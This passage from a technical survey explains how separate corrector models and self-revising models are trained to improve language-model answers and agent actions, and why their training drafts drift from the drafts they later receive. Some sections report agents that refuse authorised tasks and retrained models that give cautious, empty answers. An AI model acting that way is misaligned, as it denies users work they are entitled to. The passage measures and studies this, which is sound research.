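The better the draft, the more of it the trained corrector keeps. Ji and colleagues looked for the source of this behaviour inside a corrector with 7 billion weights. They gave it the same query and draft twice, followed once by the opening of the draft and once by the opening of the correction, and recorded its activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. They then extracted a single vector, the main direction along which the two sets of activations differed.

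They then added multiples of this vector to the activations while the corrector wrote. They measured the effect by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the draft into the output, then dividing by the draft's length. This ratio rose almost linearly with the multiple (R² of about 0.93). The corrector copied the draft at the lowest multiple and changed it much more than usual at the highest. Scans of two examples suggested that the early layers determine how much to correct and the later layers apply the corrections.

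An engineer could in principle use the vector to make a corrector more cautious with a strong generator, without retraining the corrector. But the ratio counts changes whether or not they improve the answer. An engineer would need to know the fix and break rates at each setting, which Ji and colleagues didn't report.

### What the method saves and what it costs

Ji and colleagues estimate that aligning a 70-billion-weight model with RLHF takes 22.5 times the resources needed to train a 7-billion-weight corrector. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the generator on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a reward model, takes 11.25 times as much as the corrector. For a 7-billion-weight generator, the ratios fall to 2.25 and 1.125, so the corrector saves almost nothing compared with DPO. The estimates also leave out the work of revising tens of thousands of drafts.

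Ji and colleagues admit that the corrector adds computation and time to every answer, because a second model has to run after the first. They put the delay at roughly the running time of a Llama 2 chat model of the same size and call it tolerable. The extra computation grows with use, so for a heavily used model it could eventually exceed the one-time saving in training. The user also sees nothing until the generator has finished its draft and the corrector has begun.

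### Using corrected answers to retrain the generator

Someone who has the generator's weights can avoid running the corrector on every answer by training the corrections into the generator. The generator answers a query, the corrector revises the answer, and the two answers form a preference example with the revision marked as better. RLHF or DPO then trains the generator on these examples, and the process can repeat with the improved generator.

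Ji and colleagues think this solves a problem with running RLHF for several rounds. The reward model learns from a fixed set of preferences, so it becomes less reliable as the generator's answers drift away from the answers in that set. Errors build up from round to round, and the generator may learn to write longer answers whether or not they are safe. A corrector edits the generator's latest answers, so the new pairs of original and corrected answers stay close to the generator's current outputs. The worse answer in each pair is on-policy and the better one is off-policy, though usually only slightly.

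Three rounds of training on the usual preference data made a 7-billion-weight Alpaca model's answers more helpful, but they stayed unsafe. When the model was trained on the corrector's data instead, helpfulness and safety both rose in every round.

In a second, less encouraging experiment, Ji and colleagues had the corrector revise Alpaca-7B's own answers and retrained Alpaca-7B on the revisions. Judges compared its new answers with its old ones, and each score is the share of comparisons the new answers won minus the share they lost. Plain SFT scored +14% on helpfulness and +64% on harmlessness. RLHF and DPO scored almost as high on harmlessness, but −39% and −51% respectively on helpfulness, because the model turned to cautious answers with little content. The drafts were Alpaca-7B's own, so staying close to the generator's outputs wasn't enough to prevent the loss of helpfulness.

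### Correcting one sentence at a time

Aligner waits for a complete answer. If the generator makes a mistake in its second sentence, everything after it may depend on the mistake, and the small corrector has to rewrite the rest unaided. Lou, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Stream Aligner*, moved the correction inside the writing process:

1. The generator writes the next sentence, y₁, given the query q and the answer so far, p.
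2. The corrector reads all three and writes a revised sentence, y₂, which may be a copy of y₁.
3. The revised sentence joins p, and the generator continues from there.

The loss is the same as before, except that the input also includes the earlier text: −log μ(y₂ | y₁, q, p). To create the training data, GPT-4 and two large open models revised single sentences from five Alpaca and Llama models. The rule was to rewrite bad sentences, improve neutral ones and keep good ones.

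The generator writes each new sentence after corrected text, so a small corrector can fix a mistake and let the generator do the rest of the reasoning. The results in mathematics fit this account. A corrector with 8 billion weights raised Llama3-70B-Instruct's accuracy by 3.5 points, and one with 70 billion raised it by 3.6 points after fifteen rounds and 4.1 after twenty. In another comparison, a 2-billion-weight sentence corrector helped the same generator about as much as a 70-billion-weight corrector of the original kind.

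The safety results are harder to interpret. Lou and colleagues report that a 2-billion-weight corrector improved Llama2-70B-Chat's helpfulness by 41.2% and its harmlessness by 36.0%, again measured as wins minus losses. Both figures come from round 7. Helpfulness peaked at 76.1% in round 3, when harmlessness was 9.7%, and had fallen to 9.9% by round 10. In six of the first seven rounds, the corrected answers lost more harmlessness comparisons than they won. The figures given for Aligner, 21.3% and 7.2%, match those Ji and colleagues published for a different test set, so the two methods may not have been compared on the same test set.

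Sentence-by-sentence correction also shows the user the first word in a tenth of the time Aligner takes, and its average time per token is 20% lower. But the generator must be able to continue from a partial answer that the corrector has edited, which not every company's API allows.

### Correctors for medicine and for agents

Later work has mostly applied Aligner's method to new subjects. Meng, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Med-Aligner empowers LLM medical applications for complex medical scenarios*, trained a corrector with 2 billion weights on 267,524 anonymised medical records from 21 hospital departments and attached it to eight models, including GPT-4. Average gains in helpfulness ranged from 27% to 41% on three sets of medical questions, and gains in harmlessness were 11% and 17% on two safety sets. The median gain in honesty was only 1.7%. Automatic scoring models produced these ratings,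 and no clinical trial has tested the corrector, so its effect on real diagnoses is unknown.

Correcting an agent's final answer comes too late, because the agent may already have deleted a file or sent a payment. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Thought-Aligner, which edits the short piece of reasoning that an agent writes before each action. The agent then chooses its action again from the edited thought. As in Aligner's two-stage training, the model first learns to copy 33,000 safe thoughts and then to correct 41,000 unsafe ones. Human annotators found the first unsafe thought in each run and supplied a minimal edit.

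A Thought-Aligner with 7 billion weights raised the share of safe runs for six agents from 43–69% to 92–98% on ToolEmu, a simulated test of agents with tools. Its training data included no thoughts from three of the six, including OpenAI's o3, but their gains were broadly similar to those of the other three. Helpfulness rose for five agents and fell for GPT-4.1, from 24.3% to 18.8%.

*MirrorGuard* (Zhang, Dai et al., 2026) applied the same idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Collecting examples of unsafe behaviour on real machines is slow and destructive, so the corrector was trained in a text simulation, where a program keeps track of files and windows so that a deleted file stays deleted. In use, the corrector also receives screenshots. It cut the rate of unsafe behaviour in ByteDance's UI-TARS agent from 66.5% to 13.0%, whereas GuardAgent, which blocks suspicious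 actions, cut it only to 53.9%.

A safety corrector can also make an agent too timid. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, tested this with pairs of tasks, one that looks risky but is authorised and one that looks routine but is not. They trained a 14-billion-weight corrector to keep good thoughts, redirect unsafe ones and undo needless refusals. Across ten agent set-ups, it raised completion of the authorised tasks by 18.2 points on average and blocking of the unauthorised ones by 5.4. The results for GPT-5.5 show how much depends on the training:

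| Corrector attached to GPT-5.5 | Authorised tasks completed | Unauthorised tasks handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| The same model, untrained | 46.7% | 87.6% |
| Thought-Aligner | 32.6% | 99.7% |
| Trained in both directions | 57.8% | 99.5% |

The untrained model undid many refusals but also let more unauthorised actions through. Thought-Aligner, which was trained only to make thoughts safer, left most of the refusals in place. Training in both directions had a drawback too, since GPT-5.5's safety score across all the test tasks, including openly harmful ones, fell from 99.4% to 95.5%.

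### When the rules change again

Aligner makes retraining take less compute, but a new rule may still require it. Putting the rule in the corrector's prompt is a partial solution. Ji and colleagues found that telling the trained corrector to prioritise helpfulness improved its revisions of GPT-4's answers by 21.7% on that measure, while telling it to prioritise harmlessness made almost no difference.

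Bei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyMem*, built a system around written policies that an operator can add or remove. The system turns each policy p into a small set of directions U_p in a vector space, and each query and answer into a vector z of length 1. The score

e_p = ‖U_pᵀ z‖²

is the share of z's squared length that lies along the policy's directions, so it runs from 0 to 1. A classifier reads the scores and judges whether the answer is safe. If not, the rewriter receives the text of the highest-scoring policies along with the draft, and the classifier checks the result. After a fixed number of failed attempts the system refuses to answer. A new policy needs only its description and a few labelled examples. Safe answers never reach the rewriter, so the system protects good drafts without relying on the rewriter to copy them. But the same classifier decides what to rewrite and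 when to stop, and any harm it misses the first time it may well miss again.

With a strong enough open model, training a corrector may not be necessary. In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro, with no training as a corrector, rewrote agents' reports to their users. These reports often failed because they left names unexplained or referred to things the user couldn't see. Rewriting reduced the failure rate from 52% to 36% overall, and from 72% to 47% for Claude Opus 5. However, the rewriter could find the missing facts in the record of the agent's work, which a corrector that sees only the query and the draft can't do.

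### Removing the draft

The sharpest criticism of Aligner comes from *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025), which argues that Aligner delays the first word of the answer and that its corrector may receive drafts unlike those it learned from. The experiments used Aligner-style correctors trained on a public preference set, with the rejected answers as drafts and the chosen ones as targets. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model already trained with DPO beat the reference answers on helpfulness 68% of the time. After a 1-billion-parameter corrector revised its answers, that fell to 55%. The corrector had learned to revise answers that people had rejected, but here it received good answers from a trained model.

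This suggests that how the pairs are made matters a great deal. It isn't a full test of Ji and colleagues' recipe, though, because the targets weren't revisions of the drafts and the corrector was smaller than any of theirs.

The proposed alternative does without a draft. At each step the generator suggests several possible next tokens, and a small second model weights them before the system picks one:

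P(y | x) ∝ P_generator(y | x) · Q(y | x)

Q never reads a finished answer, so it can't be given an unfamiliar draft, and the first word appears almost at once. With this module attached, the same Llama model's win rate rose from 68% to 72%. But the two models must share a vocabulary of tokens, and the system has to intervene at every token. These requirements rule out most closed models, which were a major reason to want an attachable corrector.

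## Why the drafts a corrector is trained on differ from the drafts it receives

A corrector learns from its training drafts which mistakes to expect and how often. The Aligner-style corrector that lowered a Llama model's win rate had been trained on answers that people had rejected, and then had to revise much better ones. What matters most about the drafts is how many are right and what kinds of mistake the wrong ones contain. A change in either can make a useful corrector harmful, even if its weights stay the same.

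### How much a change in drafts can matter

Suppose a corrector fixes 60% of arithmetic errors and 10% of logic errors, and introduces errors into 5% of correct drafts. The table shows the corrector's effect on 1,000 drafts from four generators.

| Generator's accuracy | Arithmetic / logic errors | Drafts fixed | Drafts broken | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% / 20% | 250 | 25 | +22.5 points |
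| 50% | 20% / 80% | 100 | 25 | +7.5 points |
| 90% | 80% / 20% | 50 | 45 | +0.5 points |
| 90% | 20% / 80% | 20 | 45 | −2.5 points |

An engineer who trained and tested this corrector on the generator in the top row would expect a large gain. If the engineer then switched to a stronger generator that made mostly logic errors, as in the bottom row, the same corrector would lower accuracy. The new generator's higher accuracy alone would remove nearly all of the gain, and its different mix of errors would turn the rest into a loss.

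A general inequality limits how far results can move. Let P be the distribution of prompts and drafts in training and Q their distribution in use. Let ℓ be any loss between 0 and 1, such as the chance that the final answer is wrong. Then

| average of ℓ under Q − average of ℓ under P | ≤ TV(P, Q)

TV is the total variation distance, ½ Σ |P − Q|, summed over every possible prompt and draft. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The inequality holds because the difference on the left equals Σ (Q − P) · ℓ. That sum is largest when ℓ is 1 on every draft that is more common in use than in training and 0 on the others. It then equals the extra probability Q gives to those drafts, which is the total variation distance.

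In the example, the shares of right drafts, arithmetic errors and logic errors are 50%, 40% and 10% for the top generator and 90%, 2% and 8% for the bottom one. The distance between the two distributions is 0.4, so the share of wrong final answers can change by at most 40 points. It falls from 27.5% to 12.5%. The final answers improve because the generator is better, even though the corrector now does harm, so a low final error rate doesn't show that correction is worthwhile. The net gain on a single draft can range from −1 to 1, twice as wide as the 0-to-1 range of the error, so the average net gain can change by at most 80 points, and it changes by 25.

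The inequality is of little use for complete texts, because two models almost never write the same long draft word for word. The distance between them is therefore usually close to 1, and the bound allows almost any result. The example gets a smaller distance by treating all arithmetic errors as alike, which is only fair if the corrector handles them equally well. The bound also assumes a fixed corrector. If the corrector were trained on the bottom generator's drafts, most of them would have right answers, and training would reward leaving those answers unchanged much more often.

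### Artificial errors

An engineer who has few real mistakes to train a corrector on can write a program that damages correct answers. This produces as many revision pairs as needed, each with a known right answer. The risk is that real mistakes look different from artificial ones. This happened with the *RL4F* critic, where artificial sorting errors made its advice worse than no advice.

Yasunaga and Liang (2021), in *Break-It-Fix-It*, measured how much this mismatch reduces a corrector's accuracy on code with syntax errors. They collected 3 million short Python snippets from GitHub and used a parser, a program that checks code against the language's grammar, to find about 38,000 broken ones. They trained their first corrector, which they call a fixer, on working snippets in which a program had dropped, inserted or replaced one to three random tokens. This fixer repaired 62.0% of the 15,000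 broken snippets in the test set.

The fixer failed mostly on errors that random damage rarely produces. It repaired 98% of missing colons but only 14% of redundant pairs of parentheses, because a random process almost never inserts both halves of a matching pair. It repaired only 25% of unexpected indents, for much the same reason. Even common errors appeared in different places than they do in people's code. People left parentheses unclosed about ten times as often in nested expressions as elsewhere, while the program removed them anywhere.

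Yasunaga and Liang's solution adds a second model, the breaker, which learns to put realistic errors into working code:

1. The fixer tries to repair real broken code, and the parser shows which repairs worked.
2. The breaker trains on these pairs in reverse, turning the repaired code back into the broken original.
3. The breaker damages working snippets, and the method keeps the results that the parser rejects.
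4. The fixer trains on the pairs from steps 1 and 3, and the cycle starts again.

After two cycles the fixer repaired 90.5% of the test snippets, including 89% of redundant pairs of parentheses and 88% of unexpected indents. The same number of rounds on random errors left accuracy at about 63%, so extra training alone can't explain the gain. Most of the improvement came from the real broken code in step 1, which brought accuracy to 88.6% without a breaker. The breaker mattered more when real examples were scarce. Trained on only a tenth of them, the fixer reached 86.7% with the breaker and 78.5% without it.

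The method helped less on C programs written by students, where accuracy rose from 66.1% to 71.7%. The starting fixer had learned from errors that researchers designed to resemble common mistakes, such as typos and wrong variable types, so there was probably less mismatch to remove. Neither test measures the break rate, since every test program was already broken. On the Python test, a repair counted as a success if the code parsed and differed from the original by fewer than five tokens, whether or not it did what the programmer intended.

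Even careful imitation of real errors may not be enough. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained three small models to correct their own steps in four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku. In a fifth of the training solutions, a program inserted one to four wrong steps, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the right step. The models were trained to write the admission and the right step, but not the error.

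Wu and colleagues checked how realistic the inserted errors were for multiplication. They collected real mistakes from versions of the same models trained only on correct solutions, and had the program generate 10,000 candidate errors for each mistake. For every model, the program reproduced at least 95% of the real mistakes exactly. They then cut solutions off just after an error and had the model continue. Gemma detected 83% of the program's errors but only 20% of the real ones. Qwen detected 78% of the real errors but corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of the program's. In a quarter of the cases where Qwen failed to correct a real error, it repeated the wrong step.

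Wu and colleagues wondered whether multiplication was a poor test, since checking a step is about as hard as doing it. In Sudoku, a move is easy to check by looking for a clash, but Qwen's recognition rate still fell from 94% on the program's errors to 8% on real ones.

Their explanation is that real errors depend on context. The program placed its errors at random, whereas a model tends to make errors where it rates a wrong step as correct, and it will probably rate the step the same way when it rechecks it. In the inequality, P and Q are distributions over both the error and its context, so they can be far apart even when the two sources produce the same wrong numbers.

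### Random and model-made errors in diffusion language models

The same comparison is possible in diffusion language models, which start from an answer with every position masked and fill in several positions at each step. The model chooses the tokens within a step independently of one another, so they may be inconsistent, and a standard model never changes a token it has already filled in. Three papers from 2026 describe training such models to correct errors they made themselves, and each compares the result with that of training on random tokens.

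*BackPlay* has the most tightly controlled comparison. It adds a small network, the correction head, to a frozen generator with 8 billion weights. The head estimates the chance that each visible token is right, and the system masks the tokens least likely to be right so the generator can fill them in again. To make training examples, *BackPlay* has the generator predict tokens while much of the text is still masked, then places these predictions in a fuller version of the text. The head learns to spot early guesses that no longer fit. For comparison, *BackPlay* also trains a second head in the same way on random tokens. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, with the average number of times the generator ran per answer in brackets.

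| Tokens filled per step | No correction | Head trained on random errors | Head trained on model-made errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.4% (160) | 75.7% (158) | 76.7% (246) |
| 3 | 61.3% (52) | 63.6% (53) | 70.8% (66) |
| 4 | 56.2% (40) | 58.4% (41) | 67.5% (50) |
| 5 | 47.7% (37) | 49.4% (36) | 59.5% (40) |

Within each row, the head trained on model-made errors scores higher, by up to ten points when the generator fills in many tokens at once. But that head also sends more tokens back, so the generator runs more often. When the number of runs is similar, its lead is smaller, at one point for about 40 runs per answer (59.5% against 58.4%) and four points for about 50 (67.5% against 63.6%).

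*Learn from Your Mistakes* (Schiff, Belhasin and colleagues, 2026) describes ProSeCo, a method that uses a single set of weights for writing and correcting. During training, the model fills in a partly masked text with its most probable tokens, then receives the filled-in text and learns to recover the original. The paper compares ProSeCo with the same 8-billion-weight model trained on a mixture of masks and random tokens. On the MATH benchmark, ProSeCo scored 55.1% and the random-token version 48.5%. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the scores were 72.6% and 64.0%.

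ProSeCo's highest scores use many extra correction steps, but it beat the random-token version even with correction switched off, at 52.0% and 69.5%. ProSeCo's training also takes two passes through the model for every example. Schiff and colleagues therefore trained a model without any correction for twice as many steps, and it still scored lower than ProSeCo. That check doesn't show how much the random-token version would have gained from longer training.

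In *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models*, Yao (2026) studied LLaDA2.1-mini, a released model that can overwrite its own tokens. The model had learned to do this from random substitutions. Yao briefly trained it further, with nearly all the wrong tokens coming from its own drafts. Accuracy on CMATH, a set of Chinese primary-school math problems, rose from 82.3% to 87.8%. It rose by less than two points on two tests of general knowledge and common sense, and stayed at 9 out of 30 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. The model also made fewer edits per hundred tokens on all four tests.

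One CMATH problem asks how far a bus goes in 24 hours if it covers 480 km in 8. The released model worked out 1,440 km but gave 4,440 as its final answer, a fluent, plausible error of a kind that random substitutions seldom produce. After the new training, it gave 1,440. However, Yao compared the new model only with the released one, and notes that a comparison with a version given the same extra training with random tokens is still needed. The new model's CMATH answers were also more than 50% longer, which may account for some of the gain.

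### Real drafts that still don't match

Real mistakes used in training can also differ from the ones the corrector later has to fix. In the simplest case, a corrector learns from one model's drafts and then revises another's, as in the worked example. Ji and colleagues used drafts from eight generators to cover a wider range of mistakes, but no such collection can include drafts from a model that doesn't exist yet.

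A generator can also change after the corrector has been trained on its drafts. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, studied this with a critic that advises an agent while the agent is being trained by reinforcement learning. They collected the agent's failures from early, middle and late in training, had another model describe the cause of each, and mapped the descriptions so that similar ones were close together. In all four test environments the failures shifted to a different part of the map, so training changed which mistakes were common as well as reducing their number.

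They then compared a critic that kept learning alongside the agent with one that stayed frozen. With Qwen3-4B as the agent, freezing the critic lowered the final score in every environment. In SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory, the score fell from 82.9 to 68.6, below the 79.1 that the agent reached with no critic. However, the frozen critic seems to have been the untrained starting model, so the drop could reflect its lack of training as well as out-of-date advice. The training curves from WebShop, a simulated online shop, are more specific evidence of out-of-date advice, because the agent with the frozen critic did well early on and then fell behind, as it would if the advice had suited only its early mistakes.

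The generator's ability to use a critic's advice also changes. Kim and colleagues point out that a critique too difficult for an early version of the generator may suit a later one, while simple advice that once helped becomes redundant. This was a second reason for updating the critic and generator in turn.

Even a frozen generator can produce unrepresentative drafts on prompts it was trained on. It may have memorised many of the answers, so it gets more of them right than it would on new problems, and its remaining errors may be unusual. In a smaller experiment, *BackPlay* trained its generator for 80 passes over a set of mathematics examples and then trained the correction head on the same set. The head still helped, but nobody measured whether training it on new problems would have made it better. An engineer can avoid reusing prompts by setting some aside for the corrector before training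 the generator.

Drafts can also differ in sampling temperature, which controls how often a model departs from its most probable next token. At a high temperature, some errors happen by chance and the model wouldn't repeat them, whereas at temperature zero every error comes from choosing the most probable token. A corrector trained on high-temperature drafts may therefore learn to fix chance errors, then receive low-temperature drafts whose errors are more consistent. Schiff and colleagues train on the most probable tokens partly because diffusion models usually generate text that way in practice. Wu and colleagues instead varied the temperature of the model doing the correcting. For Gemma and Llama, the gap between artificial and real errors in multiplication stayed above 40 points, so more varied corrections didn't solve the problem.

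If the system revises more than once, the corrector starts to receive its own revisions. In the worked example, one round on the weaker generator's drafts leaves 160 arithmetic errors, 90 logic errors and 25 newly broken drafts. Logic errors make up 36% of the original mistakes that remain, up from 20%, because the corrector fixes arithmetic errors more often. A second round gains 7 or 8 points, depending on how many of the newly broken drafts it repairs. The gain would have been 10 points if the overall fix rate had stayed at 50%. The corrector's rewrites may also contain kinds of mistake that the generator never makes. Schiff and colleagues' correction loop feeds each revision back to the corrector, although their main training method trains the model only on first drafts.

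Finally, when a model uses the same weights to write and revise, learning to revise can make its first drafts better or worse. In *BackPlay*'s smaller experiment, training the generator and correction head together lowered the accuracy of uncorrected answers from 61.3% to 60.6%. Corrected answers were 62.6% accurate, compared with 63.5% when the generator was frozen. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. In ProSeCo, learning to correct made the uncorrected answers much better. Schiff and colleagues suggest that practice on imperfect text makes the model more robust to its own earlier mistakes.

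### Separate weights don't imply mismatched drafts

A separate corrector can be trained on its own mistakes as well as on another model's, because whether it shares weights with the model that writes the drafts is independent of which drafts it is trained on.

| | Fixed set of drafts | Drafts refreshed during training |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate weights** | The drafts match if they came from the generator in use and it stays frozen. They go out of date when someone updates or replaces it. Example: Ji and colleagues, who also used other models' drafts. | The drafts match the current generator, even if it is still learning. Examples: *BackPlay*, Kim and colleagues, Li and colleagues. |
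| **Shared weights** | The drafts go out of date during training, because each update also changes how the model writes. Example: Wu and colleagues, whose errors were artificial as well. | The drafts follow the model as it changes. Examples: Schiff and colleagues, Yao. |

Matching training drafts to deployment drafts is in some ways easiest with a separate corrector and a frozen generator. An engineer can give the generator new prompts, sample drafts at the deployment temperature, and train the corrector on them for as long as necessary. When the generator and corrector share weights, training also changes the drafts, so the model has to keep producing new ones to train on. Kumar and colleagues found that training on a fixed set can leave such a model poor at correcting the drafts it currently writes.

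Even if a corrector is trained on drafts that match the generator's, the drafts it receives in use can still differ for two reasons. Users may ask different questions from those in the training set, and from the second round onwards the corrector receives its own revisions as drafts.

### DAgger and compounding errors

Robotics researchers met this last problem well before language model researchers did. In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying an expert, usually training only on situations the expert encountered. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives an example from a racing game whose track floats in space. A program learned to steer from a human expert's good laps, but training on more laps didn't stop it from falling off. The expert had stayed near the middle of the track, so the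 recordings never showed how to recover from the edge. In a Super Mario game, the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, and the program got stuck when it ended up right against one.

Their solution, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects training examples from the learner's own behaviour:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording.
2. The learner performs the task, going wherever its own decisions lead.
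3. The expert states the right action for every situation the learner reached.
4. These examples join all the earlier ones, the learner trains again on the whole collection, and the process returns to step 2.

At the end, the learner keeps the version that did best in validation. After five iterations, the program trained with DAgger almost never fell off the track in the racing game, and after fifteen it never fell off.

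Ross and colleagues also give bounds on the total cost of a learner's mistakes. Suppose a task has T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and the learner chooses the wrong action with probability ε in situations the expert would reach. Its expected total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as

T² · ε

There are T chances to make the first mistake, and after it the learner may be in unfamiliar territory, where every remaining step can go wrong. If ε is instead the error rate in situations that the learner itself reaches, the excess is at most

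u · T · ε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When recovery is easy, u is a small constant and the cost grows in proportion to T. If one mistake ruins everything that follows, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. DAgger achieves the second kind of bound, plus a constant, after a number of iterations roughly proportional to u · T. Here ε is the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations collected. The guarantee therefore depends on the learner being able to represent a good policy, and on an expert who can answer for any situation.

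For a corrector, each revision is a step and each draft is a situation. With one revision, T is 1, and for ε = 0.01 and u = 1 both bounds equal 0.01. The corrector can still do badly on unfamiliar drafts, as in the worked example, but it never receives a draft containing its own mistakes. (Errors can still build up within a revision, because the corrector writes it token by token, as any language model does.) With five revisions the bounds are 0.25 and 0.05, and with twenty they are 4 and 0.2. These are worst cases, and a corrector that stops when a compiler accepts the code, for example, will usually do much better.

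DAgger helps little when a learner's outputs barely affect its later inputs, as Ross and colleagues' third experiment shows. The program read handwritten words one letter at a time, and its guess at the previous letter was only a small part of its input. DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%, a much smaller improvement than in the games.

Compounding matters most for correctors that act many times within one task. Thought-Aligner edits an agent's reasoning before every action, and Stream Aligner revises an answer sentence by sentence, so both soon work on text shaped by their own earlier edits. This may partly explain why Stream Aligner's helpfulness score falls in later rounds. Among methods for training correctors, Welleck and colleagues' exploration step is closest to DAgger, because it adds the corrector's revisions to the pool and trains on the whole pool. But it has no expert to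 supply corrections, so the corrector learns nothing from a new kind of mistake until the pool contains a better answer to the same problem.

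## The case for a single model trained by reinforcement learning to revise itself

The third position is that one model should both write the draft and revise it, without a separate corrector. As training changes the model, it keeps practising on the mistakes it currently makes.

Two 2024 papers, both co-written by Aviral Kumar, developed this position. *Recursive Introspection*, by Qu, Zhang and colleagues, introduced RISE, which alternates between collecting a model's attempts and training the model on them. Kumar and colleagues then introduced SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning), which continuously trains the model on answers it has just written. Both methods need an answer key or similar checker during training. Unlike training a separate corrector, they also need access to the generator's weights.

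### RISE

The simplest way to teach revision would be to have a stronger model revise its own answers and train the learner to imitate it. Qu and colleagues expected this to work badly. A stronger model makes different mistakes from the learner, and even the strong models of the time were poor at improving their own answers. They could still write a good answer to a problem that had defeated a smaller model, though. RISE therefore takes the mistakes from the learner and, in its main form, the better answers from a stronger model:

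1. The current model attempts a problem. After a wrong answer, it receives a message that the answer is incorrect, along with the question again. It gets one attempt in the first round of training, up to two in the second, and so on.
2. If every attempt is wrong, a better answer takes the place of the next one. A stronger model such as GPT-3.5 reads the failed attempts and writes five answers, or the learner itself writes sixteen, and a checker picks the best.
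3. The learner trains on the whole sequence of attempts, with more weight on right answers.
4. The process repeats with the newly trained model writing the attempts. Each round of training starts from the original weights and uses the examples from every round so far, much as DAgger does.

Step 3 is a simple form of RL on stored data. It maximises the sum, over all attempts t, of

w_t · log π(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}), where w_t = exp( (r_t − r̄) / τ )

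The reward r_t is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ is the average reward over the attempts at that problem, and τ sets how strongly the weights differ. Suppose τ is 1 and the model fails once before answering correctly. The average reward is 0.5, so the wrong answer gets a weight of 0.61 and the right one 1.65. If the model solves a problem on its first attempt, that answer gets a weight of 1. If the formula used r_t alone, it would get 2.72, and easy problems would dominate the training. Wrong answers keep some weight because Qu and colleagues got better results from training on all the attempts than on only the successful ones.

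One test problem shows the kind of revision the method can produce. Mike scores 4 points in his first 20 minutes of ping pong and 25% more in the next 20, and the model must find his total. It first calculated 8 points for the second period, for a total of 12. On its second attempt, it calculated that 25% of 4 is 1, so Mike scored 5 points in the second period, for a correct total of 9.

### How RISE did with different training data

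In tests without an answer key, the system tells the model after every attempt that its answer was wrong, even when it was right. After five attempts, it takes the most common answer. The five-attempt score therefore measures the combined effect of revising and voting rather than the accuracy of the last revision. Voting helps when the model gives up a right answer because it was told the answer was wrong. For example, one model solved a problem about flowers on the first attempt, switched to a wrong answer on the third, and later returned to the right one.

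The table shows results on the GSM8K word problems after one round of training.

| Model | Failed attempts written by | Better answers written by | First attempt | After five attempts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Untrained | | 10.5% | 11.1% | +0.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | Itself | Stronger model | 35.6% | 50.7% | +15.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Stronger model | 27.1% | 45.2% | +18.1 |
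| Mistral 7B | Untrained | | 33.7% | 39.0% | +5.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Itself | Stronger model | 35.3% | 59.2% | +23.9 |
| Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Stronger model | 38.2% | 62.7% | +24.5 |
| Mistral 7B | Itself | Itself | 36.8% | 39.5% | +2.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | Untrained | | 45.3% | 52.5% | +7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | Itself | Itself | 65.6% | 73.8% | +8.2 |

Llama 2 couldn't reliably follow the format of repeated attempts, so before RISE it was trained to imitate a stronger model's conversations. This brought it to 32.9% on the first attempt and 39.2% after five. A second round of RISE raised these scores to 37.3% and 55.0%.

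Qu and colleagues tested whether the failed attempts needed to be the learner's own. On GSM8K, training on the learner's attempts worked better than training on a stronger model's data alone. They give the same explanation as DAgger, that when the model is used, its input will include its own earlier attempts. SFT on the stronger model's answers, with no failed attempts, was also much weaker, scoring 27.4% on the first attempt and 34.0% after five.

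Swapping attempts between the two small models gave mixed results. Mistral learned better from Llama 2's failed attempts than from its own, while Llama 2 did worse with Mistral's. Qu and colleagues suspect that a weak model finds a stronger model's mistakes too hard to learn from. However, both models gained slightly more over five attempts when trained on the other's mistakes, and the main difference was in first-attempt accuracy. Llama 2's gain may look larger partly because its low first score left more room for improvement. Even so, these figures don't show that a model must learn revision from its own mistakes.

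The better answers seem to have mattered more. When Mistral supplied its own better answers, its gain from further attempts fell from 5.3 to 2.7 points. (The paper gives 6.6 instead of 2.7, which doesn't match the accuracies beside it.) Llama 3's gain rose by only one point, though its first attempts became far more accurate. Qu and colleagues had enough computing power for only one round of this version, and thought it would need many more rounds or a fully online form of RL, in which the model trains on new answers as it writes them.

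RISE's examples always show a wrong answer followed by another attempt, so a model can't learn from them to leave a right answer alone. Qu and colleagues tried adding one more attempt after each right answer. Llama 2's five-attempt score fell from 50.7% to 46.2% when the added attempt was a copy of the right answer, but rose slightly, to 51.1%, when it was a different right answer. They suspected that the model had learned a misleading pattern from the duplicated text.

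They also suggested that a model might fix an answer it had just got wrong because its earlier attempts give it more text to work from, which lets it spread a hard calculation over several steps. This helps only if the model has the knowledge it needs. They expected the same training to encourage invented answers on factual questions.

### Two ways supervised fine-tuning went wrong

Kumar and colleagues wanted to train a model to revise its answers without using a stronger model. They began with SFT, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and problems from the MATH benchmark. They had the model answer each problem, then told it that its solution might contain an error and instructed it to correct the error if there was one. Unlike the message in RISE, this instruction doesn't reveal whether the answer was wrong.

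They built training data from these answers in two ways. STaR, an existing method for training a model on its own successes, kept cases where the model had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and ran for three rounds. Pair-SFT matched wrong answers with right answers to the same problem, much as Welleck and colleagues had done, but trained one model to both answer and revise, and left out their exploration step. A second version of each method added examples where both answers were right. Fixes and breaks in the table are shares of all problems.

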